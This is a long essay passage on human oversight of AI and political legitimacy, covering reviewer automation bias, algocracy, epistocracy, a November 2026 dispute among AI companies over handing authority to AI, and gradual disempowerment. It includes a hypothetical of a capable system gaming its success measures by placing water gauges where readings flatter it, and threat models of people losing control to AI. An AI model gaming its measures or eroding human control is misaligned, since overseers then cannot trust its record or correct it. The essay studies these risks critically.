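Still, screening is easier to oversee than most work by AI agents. A radiologist looks at every scan and so keeps practising. If the software marks a suspicious area, the radiologist can examine that area without knowing how the software works. Biopsies and later diagnoses show whether a reading was correct, and the trial gave the riskiest scans a second reader. A reviewer approving an agent's budget proposal may have none of these advantages.

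### What better design can fix

Many of these failures had little to do with a difference in ability. The Polish job advisers needed more time, clear guidelines and managers who would accept changes. Robodebt's staff needed different targets. A developer who faces 200 prompts a day might do better with ten, if the agent has firm limits on what it can do and groups related actions. Passi and Singh also suggest letting users click on any part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it.

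Simple visual checks can help too. In the fruit fly laboratory, one agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong.

But reviewers can't catch every error by looking at the graph. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame, and the graph will still look right. A team that knows about this problem can write a test for it, so missing the error is a failure of design rather than of human ability.

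Detailed instructions also prevent some mistakes, but they reduce the benefit of delegating, because an overseer who specifies every step has already done much of the agent's work. The laboratory's scientists debated how much of the method to include in their instructions, and one worried that too much detail would "smuggle a solution" into the test.

A different kind of failure remains when the system is simply better at the task than its reviewer. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of every 100 cases, the system is right and the reviewer wrong in

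100 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 19

and the reviewer is right and the system wrong in

100 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 4

A reviewer who overruled the system every time they disagreed with it would correct four mistakes and introduce 19. Accepting all of its answers would give better results, but to an auditor it would look exactly like automation bias.

More time, authority or rest won't solve this unless it makes the reviewer more accurate or helps them tell the four cases from the 19. Reviewers may be able to tell them apart if they have information the system lacks, or if the system provides evidence they can check themselves, like a mark on a scan. Where neither is possible, the difference in ability causes the failure, and a better interface won't fix it.

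The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. This is good advice, but it leaves reviewers checking systems that rarely make mistakes, and Wolfe's experiment suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes when they are rare.

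### Pauses, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled. One is to make people pause and think, for instance by having them record their own decision before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to use them. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also suits short tasks better than long ones. A doctor can diagnose a patient before seeing the AI's suggestion, but it would be impractical for a reviewer to write 10,000 lines of code to compare with an agent's.

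The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks and a rest after demanding decisions. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from older research on attention, not from studies of people reviewing AI agents. EU aviation rules limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from them, but Article 14 of the AI Act sets no such limit for human overseers.

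Practice without AI is the usual answer to skill loss, and the World Economic Forum article gives the example of pilots, who have to fly regularly without the autopilot. But in the Polish endoscopy study, the centres still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without AI in the three months after it arrived, and the detection rate in those procedures fell anyway. Either this much practice wasn't enough or the fall had another cause. The study didn't test whether more training would have reversed it.

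Planting errors can help when real ones are rare. Airport scanners sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into a bag's X-ray, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught it. This makes threats seem less rare and shows managers who needs a break or more training. An office could do the same by planting errors in an AI agent's reports.

Organisations can also watch for signs that reviewers have stopped checking, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know someone is timing them might also just wait longer before clicking "approve".

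Green's proposal puts the burden on the institution instead of the reviewer. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the Polish job centres, this would have meant testing, before the program sorted anyone, whether advisers with a normal workload could spot wrong categories.

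## Must citizens understand the decisions that bind them?

Oversight can make decisions more accurate without giving the people they bind any part in them. If the Polish job centres had run the test Green proposes and found that their advisers were good at spotting wrong categories, fewer job seekers would have ended up with too little support. But a woman who asked why the program had put her in the category with the least support might still have received no answer she could follow or dispute.

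Whether this matters depends on what makes public power legitimate, meaning what gives a government the right, and not just the strength, to tax, fine or imprison people. Danaher rejects two extreme answers, pure instrumentalism, which judges a procedure only by its results, and pure proceduralism, which judges it only by how it treats people. An instrumentalist could approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and a proceduralist could approve of a respectful procedure that led to bad decisions. On Danaher's mixed view, an accurate system can still lack something that legitimacy requires.

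### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which computer programs collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can contribute. No machine has to seize power. A tax office that lets software choose whom to audit is already an example. His argument, published in 2016, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
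2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's participation and comprehension.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

The conclusion is modest, because a threat to legitimacy is one cost among others and a government may decide that the benefits outweigh it.

He defends the second premise with three observations about software. Companies protect their programs as trade secrets, and governments keep theirs confidential so that people can't game them. Programs that learn from data form their own rules, and often nobody can say exactly why they produced a given result. They also run on top of other programs, so understanding one program may not be enough. A legislature could abolish the secrecy despite resistance from powerful interests, but the other two obstacles would remain.

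Danaher separates this worry from a more familiar one about hidden systems, which gather and use personal data without people's knowledge or consent. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years. That case was about privacy. An opaque system raises a different problem, because people cannot get at the reasoning behind its decisions. A claimant who willingly handed over every document could still receive an opaque decision, while a program that used stolen data could follow a rule that a child would understand. (He uses "opaque" broadly, so that it also covers incomprehensible reasons.)

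Suppose a tax office audits a café owner and tells her only that its program picks out likely tax evaders. Danaher considers this too little, because a state that respects people as moral equals can't coerce them on the strength of a general assurance that its system works. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system relies on, but they don't need every detail. If the office tells the café owner that her takings were low for the amount of food she bought, she can reply that her freezer broke and she had to throw the food away. She couldn't reply to a list of ten thousand numerical weights, even though it would be a more complete explanation.

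### Reasons that others could accept

The first premise has support from John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, two of the most influential political philosophers of the last century. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) starts from the fact that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and philosophy. When they exercise power over one another on fundamental questions, they therefore owe one another reasons that people with different beliefs could reasonably accept. This requirement is called public reason.

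Rawls gives the example of Michael Servetus, who was burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept the reason as a free and equal citizen. Understanding a reason is therefore not enough, but it is still necessary, because people can't judge whether a reason is acceptable if they don't know what it means.

The duty to give such reasons falls on judges, officials and candidates for office. Ordinary citizens do their part by asking which laws they would pass if they were legislators, and by rejecting politicians who don't give acceptable reasons. Rawls also requires officials to believe sincerely that the reasons they would offer are sufficient. An official who relays an AI system's recommendation that she can't understand will find that hard. She may sincerely believe that the system is usually right,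 but that is then the only reason she can offer, and citizens would have to accept it as grounds for, say, restricting their right to protest.

Rawls, however, applied public reason only to constitutional essentials, such as voting rules and basic liberties, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. An AI-written bus timetable would probably need no justification of this kind. Critics doubt that anyone can separate these matters from the rest of government, since almost everything a government does affects somebody's rights or resources. But if they can be separated, Rawls's view supports Danaher's first premise for only part of what governments do.

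*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* extends the idea to software. It argues that we can't expect citizens to abide by the outputs of algorithms whose standards they may reasonably reject, and these standards include standards of evidence as well as moral ones. For instance, a program that flags benefit fraud has to treat some level of suspicion as enough to stop a payment. A claimant could accept every fact the program used and still think that level too low.

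### Laws that people make together

Habermas was more concerned with how laws are made. He held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could jointly accept its foreseeable consequences without coercion, and that people can establish this only by arguing with one another as equals. In his view, legitimate law must likewise come from discussion among free and equal citizens. *Constitutional state and democracy* quotes his requirement that institutions provide for "effective participation" in forms of communication that the law itself guarantees.

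Rost points out that an AI decision-maker could fail Rawls's test if citizens can't assess the reasons it offers. However clearly it explains itself, it would still fail Habermas's test, because it isn't a member of the community whose discussions are supposed to produce the law.

Imagine that an AI system issues a new housing law along with two pages of reasons that everyone can follow and most people find fair. The law might satisfy Rawls, but no citizen had any part in making it. Now imagine that the public debates housing for a year, after which parliament votes to adopt an AI system's formula that nobody can follow. Citizens took part this time, but no one can give them the reasons for the formula. (Habermas might add that they had no proper debate about the formula if they couldn't tell what was in it.)

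The remedies differ too. Better tools for reading an AI system's reasoning could fix the problem with the formula, but not the problem with the law that nobody debated. Parliament could fix that one by treating the law as a draft that members and the public could amend or reject. This is much easier than making a system's reasoning readable and requires no new technology, but it does require enough time for a real debate.

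### Neither resistance nor accommodation

If algocracy threatens legitimacy, citizens could try to block or dismantle it. Danaher doubts that they could do so everywhere, since the technology is widespread and easy to overlook. He also doubts that they should. Tax agencies, for example, have too few staff to compare all the financial records they hold, and software that finds evaders brings in money for public services.

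Dismantling a system might also make the procedure less fair. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that automated profiling could protect minorities from the unconscious bias of police and border officials. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into software, but he accepts that procedures that are harder to understand may sometimes be fairer.

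The alternative is to keep the systems and let people participate in some other way. Human review is the obvious way, and a 1995 EU directive already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Danaher objects that nobody can properly review a process that people can't interpret. If experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to take their word for it, which shifts power to the experts.

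Danaher therefore considers ways to help citizens directly. Drugs or implants that improve thinking, which he had defended in 2013, might bring ordinary people up to the level of experts but not to that of the systems. Cameras and sensors that citizens turn on the authorities would collect more data without explaining it. Personal AI assistants would depend on whoever built them, and large organisations would still hold the best data. He adds that in chess, the best human-computer teams at the time didn't include the strongest human players, because top players were too inclined to second-guess the computer. People who did well with an AI assistant might therefore do so by deferring to it, which wouldn't improve their understanding.

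His best hope is for the law to restrict governments to systems that the ablest people can understand, and for enhancement to bring everyone else up to that level. He is pessimistic about enhancement, and ten years later no such enhancement exists. But the legal restriction would be worth having on its own, since it would guarantee that somebody could explain each decision.

### Is opacity itself the problem?

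Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies. In Volkov's view, opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. AI decision-makers do not seem to have those obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards philosophers developed for human rulers apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate therefore needs a new argument.

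The first half of this is persuasive. A program that times traffic lights may be opaque, but it's hard to name a right that its opacity violates. But a minister who won't say why she closed a hospital breaks a duty to the people who used it.

The second half of Volkov's argument is less convincing as a defence of governments. A program may not owe anyone an explanation, just as a flood that destroys a hospital doesn't, but a minister chooses to use the program. If she lets it decide which hospitals to close, she still has a duty to explain the closures, so the argument changes who is at fault without removing the fault. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites the philosopher Seth Lazar for a similar view, that those who design and use such systems owe people enough reasons to judge whether they are governed legitimately.

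### When a good record might be enough

Instrumentalists would say that if an AI system shortened hospital waits and reduced crime, citizens wouldn't need to follow its reasoning. Rost regards this as the strongest case for AI government, but argues that it still requires a standard of success that doesn't come from the system and a way to notice when the system falls short. For example, a hospital system can shorten its waiting list by making it harder to join, a trick people have learned to look for. A much more capable system might satisfy a measure in ways that its overseers wouldn't recognise as a trick, and they would then need the system's own abilities to tell whether the measure still captured what they cared about.

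The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" allows an authority to be legitimate even when people don't understand its decisions. It is legitimate if they do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a patient who wants to recover has good reason to take the dose a doctor prescribes, even if she knows no pharmacology.

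Suppose an AI system tells farmers how much water each may take from a shared river. They already have reason not to drain the river, and they don't have to understand hydrology if the system keeps it flowing. But as Rost explains, they must be able to judge the system's record for themselves, by comparing what happened with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the system. The farmers could look at earlier years, or at a similar river that the system doesn't manage.

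A very capable system could undermine both comparisons. If it manages every river in the country and has changed what farmers plant, no similar river outside its control remains for comparison, and earlier years are a poor guide. It might also anticipate how people will measure its success. If it decides where to put the water gauges, it could choose places where the readings make the river seem in better condition than it is.

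Raz added a further condition, under which even an authority with an excellent record has no claim to obedience on matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would put the choice of a spouse in this category. A democrat might also include the constitution, in which case no record would entitle an AI system to rewrite it.

### Central banks and tax codes

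Citizens already live under many rules and decisions they don't understand. In 2012 the US National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the tax service, put the federal tax code at almost four million words. Reading it once at average speed would take about 35 working days. Few people could explain how a central bank's interest rate affects their rent. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every such decision, hardly any modern government would be legitimate.

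Danaher acknowledges our dependence on experts. He calls it a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can, and worries that giving experts better technology will make it worse. But his first premise looks too demanding if it requires much more of AI systems than of a tax office.

Citizens today have access to people who understand the decisions that bind them. An accountant can explain a tax bill, and a court can check it. Central banks publish the minutes of their meetings and hold press conferences, and their leaders testify before legislators who have economists on their staff. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues more generally that people can understand bureaucratic decisions, even though they are complex, and that this makes it possible to correct unfair ones.

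This suggests a weaker requirement, that each decision be understood by someone whom citizens or their representatives can question. That seems sufficient for most of what governments do, provided that people can question the expert in practice. A taxpayer who can't afford an accountant doesn't have that option. An expert employed by the agency that made the decision may have reasons to defend it, so other experts have to be free to disagree. The answers also have to be usable. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on a distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. An agency can release so much information that nobody finds the part that matters.

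The weaker requirement would permit many systems that no ordinary citizen could follow, but it would rule out decisions whose reasons no person understood, because nobody could answer questions about them. An official could still describe the system's record, but that would not answer the café owner's question.

Abiri thinks governments can offer substitutes when they can't explain each decision. They could publish stable principles for what a system is meant to do and what it won't do, send short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Published principles are useful even if nobody understands the system, because outsiders can compare them with its results. The letters are more doubtful, because if nobody understands why the system refused a claim, nobody can tell whether the letter gives the true reason.

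### Eric Loomis's appeal

An American court faced a version of this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the appeal of the man whose judge had consulted a secret COMPAS risk score. The program predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and personal history. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* says this history can include the relationship between the person's parents. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the program had weighed these facts. He also argued that a prediction based on groups of other offenders denied him an individual sentence.

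Wisconsin's supreme court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the score and could check the answers and public records that went into it, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. As Rost notes, judges could still consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, but the court barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

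By Danaher's standard, Loomis was owed more. He was like a café owner who may check that the tax office copied her invoices correctly but may not learn what looked suspicious about them. The court didn't meet the weaker requirement either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The company that made COMPAS knew how it worked and had asked to submit a brief, but the court refused.

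Keeping the score advisory matters because a human judge still has to give reasons that the defendant can follow and appeal. But the restriction is hard to apply, because the court allowed judges to consult the score when considering whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community, and that question is difficult to separate from whether to send him to prison.

The secrecy didn't prevent all criticism. Rost cites an investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, who compared people's scores in a Florida county with their later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated a higher risk. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true, and the public can debate which kind of fairness matters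 more without seeing the formula. This is evidence for Raz's view that people can judge a system by its record. The investigation would have been little help to Loomis, though, because a pattern across thousands of people couldn't show whether his own score was wrong.

### Trust and the feeling of control

A government also needs people to accept its decisions, whatever philosophers conclude it owes them. Abiri defines "legitimacy" sociologically, as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, and argues that good performance doesn't guarantee it. For example, social media let far more people speak to the public, but many of them came to question why a few companies should set the rules.

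Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in the United Kingdom react when the state uses AI. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare and bail. The researchers randomly chose which version people saw. One version described human officials doing the job, and another described AI doing it with clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits, but one warned that the state would come to depend on AI, another that people couldn't effectively challenge the AI's decisions, and the third that people couldn't see how it reached them.

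After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. For example, they rated how far they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

The version with only benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.50. People can apparently trust a government more while feeling less in control of it. Adding a warning raised the sense of lost control to between 5.36 and 5.43 and lowered trust below its level in the version with human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

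Wuttke and colleagues see a danger of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to use more AI until the public notices what it has lost. The experiment makes this plausible but can't show that it will happen, because it measured people's reactions immediately after they read a few paragraphs. None of the versions of the text warned that human officials can also be hard to understand or challenge, so part of the effect may come from reading about faults in government rather than from AI.

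The three warnings also had almost the same effect. People who read that they couldn't see how AI reached its decisions felt no less in control than those who read that the state couldn't manage without it. The results therefore give no reason to think that the public minds a lack of understanding more than dependence or the lack of a way to object. And feeling in control is not the same as having control. A government could keep people from feeling less in control by never telling them that it uses AI, but they would then have even less control than before.

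## Does better judgement give a right to decide?

An AI system that could explain every decision in terms citizens understood would remove most of Danaher's worry about legitimacy, but it wouldn't follow that the system should decide. Some people think it should if it also judged better than any parliament, because leaving decisions to humans would then mean worse hospitals, more crime and avoidable deaths.

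The idea that those who know most should rule is at least as old as Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern. The American philosopher David Estlund calls this "epistocracy". He rejects it, but he has stated the case for it unusually clearly.

### The case for rule by the wise

Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, breaks the case into three claims:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
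2. A few people know the better answers much more reliably than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

The case for rule by the wisest is stronger for an AI system than for a few people. People who claimed to be wise enough to rule usually had something to gain from ruling, and nobody could test their wisdom first. But if an AI system wrote the budgets of several willing cities for ten years, and a reliable comparison showed 1,000 fewer deaths a year than under the city councils, anyone who wanted to bring the councils back would have to explain why democratic procedure was worth 1,000 lives a year.

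*Estlund on Epistocracy* notes that many democrats deny the first claim and say that politics is a matter of preference. Estlund finds this unconvincing, and in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) he relies only on the modest point that if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Someone who thinks no political decision can be wrong can't object that handing power to an AI system would be wrong.

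The second claim is already partly true of AI. AI systems match the best forecasters on short-term questions, and they solve physics problems that would take an expert a day. But METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and nobody has comparable evidence about whether they are better than people at judging whether a tax is fair. Estlund's reply works even if they are, because he disputes the third claim.

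### "What makes you boss?"

A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but still has to ask the patient's permission. Most people never gave their government permission to rule them, so its authority has to come from somewhere else. Estlund argues that expertise alone can't provide it. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the belief that expertise is enough the expert/boss fallacy.

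Estlund compares political expertise with religion. If one religion is true, its followers know something important that everyone else has missed. That doesn't entitle them to rule people who, for understandable reasons, don't believe it. He concludes that a justification for political power has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He leaves open exactly which views are disqualified, but one of them is the belief that one's own race should rule the others.

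Estlund thinks no group of experts passes this test. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), he considered whether college graduates or economists should make the decisions. He argued that the idea fails because some reasonable citizens could doubt that it would lead to better decisions, even if their doubt is mistaken.

Estlund doesn't think fairness alone justifies democracy either. Tossing a coin between two policies is fair, but few people would accept it as a way to make law. He thinks democracy must also make better decisions than chance would. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict is binding even when it is wrong. A neighbour who knows that an acquitted man is guilty has no right to lock him up. But the verdict is binding only because trials tend to get things right.

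Estlund admits that some procedures may be more accurate than democracy. He claims only that democracy is the most accurate of those acceptable to all qualified points of view. If every reasonable person came to accept that an AI system judges better, as they accept that a calculator is better at long division, his objection would no longer apply.

That could happen with flood forecasts. It is much harder to imagine with moral questions, because people would judge the system partly by its answers. A Catholic and an atheist might each test it by asking about abortion, and whatever it answered, one of them would probably think it was wrong.

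### Dahl's objections to guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a qualified few "guardianship" and argued against it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Some of his objections depend on the limits of human guardians. He pointed out, for example, that experts are specialists, so a person who understands missiles may know nothing about hospitals. An AI system with expert knowledge of every field would not have this weakness.

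Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay honest once they had power. Citizens would still have to worry about whose purposes an AI system served, even though it has no relatives to favour. Training may have given it aims that nobody intended, and the company that trains it has interests of its own.

His other objections don't depend on human limits. Technical decisions often contain moral ones, such as how much risk of accidental war to accept in exchange for a stronger deterrent, and engineering knowledge can't settle those. People also become more responsible by taking part in decisions, and a perfect guardian would leave them none to make, so this objection gets stronger as the guardian gets better.

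Dahl accepted the use of experts. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still change doctors, and a parliament can take back a task it has delegated. But he objected to people giving up the final say, which they can't count on getting back.

### Brennan's competent electorate

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), but he agrees with Estlund that expertise doesn't give anyone the right to rule others. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him as saying that a nutritionist may not force anyone onto a diet, even one that would do them good. Brennan relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", which holds, roughly, that people who are ignorant or unreasonable about politics should not have power over others. He thinks citizens shouldn't be subject to laws that depend on voters who know nothing about the issues, just as a defendant shouldn't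 go to prison because of jurors who slept through the trial.

This tenet takes power away from some people without giving anyone else a right to it. Among human voters, that leaves the competent ones in charge. By Brennan's standard, a juror who followed the evidence is competent even if a cleverer juror was available. So a supporter of AI rule can't use the tenet to disqualify all voters, and leave only the system, on the grounds that the system is more competent than they are.

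A better AI system therefore doesn't disqualify anyone. Voters might become incompetent in Brennan's sense if laws grew too complicated for anyone to understand. But if AI systems had written those laws, they would have caused the incompetence that was supposed to justify their power.

Brennan has also discussed a scheme that lets everyone keep their vote. The government would ask all citizens what they want, test their political knowledge and record facts such as their age and income. Statisticians would then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had done well on the test. AI could make that estimate more accurate. The scheme would correct for the public's ignorance while keeping its values, which makes it more attractive than rule by experts, but whoever wrote the test could influence the result.

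### Landemore and the value of different mistakes

The political scientist Hélène Landemore attacks the second claim. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a few experts, who tend to think alike. One of her supports is a formula from the social scientist Scott Page:

group's error = average individual error − diversity

The individual errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's own average.

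Suppose a flood would reach 100 homes, and three residents guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, an average of 375. Their average guess is 105, and the guesses differ from it by 25, 5 and 20, which gives a diversity of 350. The group's error is

375 − 350 = 25

which is the square of the 5 homes by which 105 misses. The best individual guess, 110, has an error of 100, so the group beats all its members.

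The formula is always true, but it doesn't compare the group with anyone outside it. An AI system that guessed 97 would have an error of 9, which is smaller than the group's. If a system does judge much better than people, Landemore's claim that the many outperform the few is no longer a reason to prefer democracy to rule by that system.

Her argument still gives a reason to keep people involved. The residents' 105 and the system's 97 average 101, for an error of 1. Combining them helped because they were wrong in opposite directions. If the residents had averaged 125, the combined guess would have been 111, with an error of 121, and the city would have done better to use the system's guess alone. People therefore help when their mistakes differ from the system's and are not too large. Several AI models may be a poor substitute for people, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes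 become more alike as the models improve.

### Agreeing on the facts

All these calculations need a correct answer to compare the guesses with. Political disputes often don't have one that everyone recognises, even when the facts are clear.

Suppose a new road would save drivers 50,000 hours a year and destroy ten hectares of ancient woodland. An AI system may predict both figures perfectly. Building the road is then worthwhile only if each hectare of woodland is worth less than

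50,000 / 10 = 5,000

hours of drivers' time a year. Two residents could accept every prediction and still vote differently, because one of them cares more about the wood.

Better predictions would settle some disputes of this kind. A resident who supports the road because she thinks it will save 200,000 hours might change her mind on hearing the real figure. An AI system could also show residents which of their disagreements are about facts, and what they would give up under each compromise.

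If some moral views are better than others, as Estlund accepts, AI systems might be better than people at finding them, so their expertise may not be limited to facts. A system might show a resident that her view of the wood contradicts what she said about a park last year. That could persuade her to change her vote. But if she listened and still disagreed, being correct would not give the system the right to overrule her.

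### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue about this in public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

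Mills also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Supporters of handing over decisions point to self-driving cars. Once a car is statistically safer than human drivers, it is reasonable to let it drive. This is a good argument about cars, but the passenger chooses the car and the destination, so she is in the same position as the doctor's patient. Better accident statistics would not give a government the authority to ban human driving for people who had not agreed to it.

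Amodei rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he also argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks.

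The distinction is a good one, and it resembles Dahl's between delegating a task and giving up the final say. Most of the remarks that Mills collected concern tasks, but one is harder to classify. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Deciding how a country shares out its income is much closer to governing than to a task like driving. A series of limited tasks can also add up to a good deal of governing.

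Other executives were firmer in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". His criticism was fair, since all these companies sell systems that take over more and more work.

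Five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more concrete proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

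OpenAI's reason for proposing limits is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

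The measure it suggests, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity might help people predict that a more capable model is coming, but it can't show whether they could follow the model's reasons.

Marshall (2026) was also concerned, writing in the *Time* article *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. The executives' public positions are closer than their tone suggests, because none of them defends government by AI. They disagree mainly about which tasks to automate and whether their rivals mean what they say.

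### A handover that nobody chooses

Publicly rejecting a handover may not prevent one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over governments, economies and culture even if no AI system seizes power and nobody decides to give it up.

Their argument starts with why states serve people at all. Elections are the obvious reason, but states have also needed their citizens to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the courts and offices. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states serving their citizens, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

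AI could reduce workers' leverage over the state by doing their work. Suppose a state collects 100 in taxes, of which 60 comes from workers. A strike that halved the workers' taxes would cost the state 30% of its revenue. Now suppose taxes on AI companies' profits raise total revenue to 300, while workers' taxes fall to 30. The same strike would cost the state 15, or 5% of its revenue. The state could afford better public services than before, but it would have much less reason to listen to the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

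Competition pushes companies and governments to rely less on human judgement. A company that insists on careful human review loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps slow human officials fears falling behind its rivals. Politicians might still win elections and sign laws, but they would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Each of these steps could be sensible, and someone who refused to take them might be replaced. Companies that profit from automation could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make this shift harder to stop.

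The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Democracies also look after pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Elections can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and that no country has yet had to rely on elections alone to protect its people.

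Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. New technologies have usually met organised resistance, political conflict and changes of course. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank, so fear of losing control could produce a backlash long before AI systems could take it.

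There is already some sign of this in a survey Castro cites, where 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community. But opposition works through votes, strikes and protests, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and protests to lose force as states need people less. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they still have that leverage. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a conflict but no good reason to think the public would win it.

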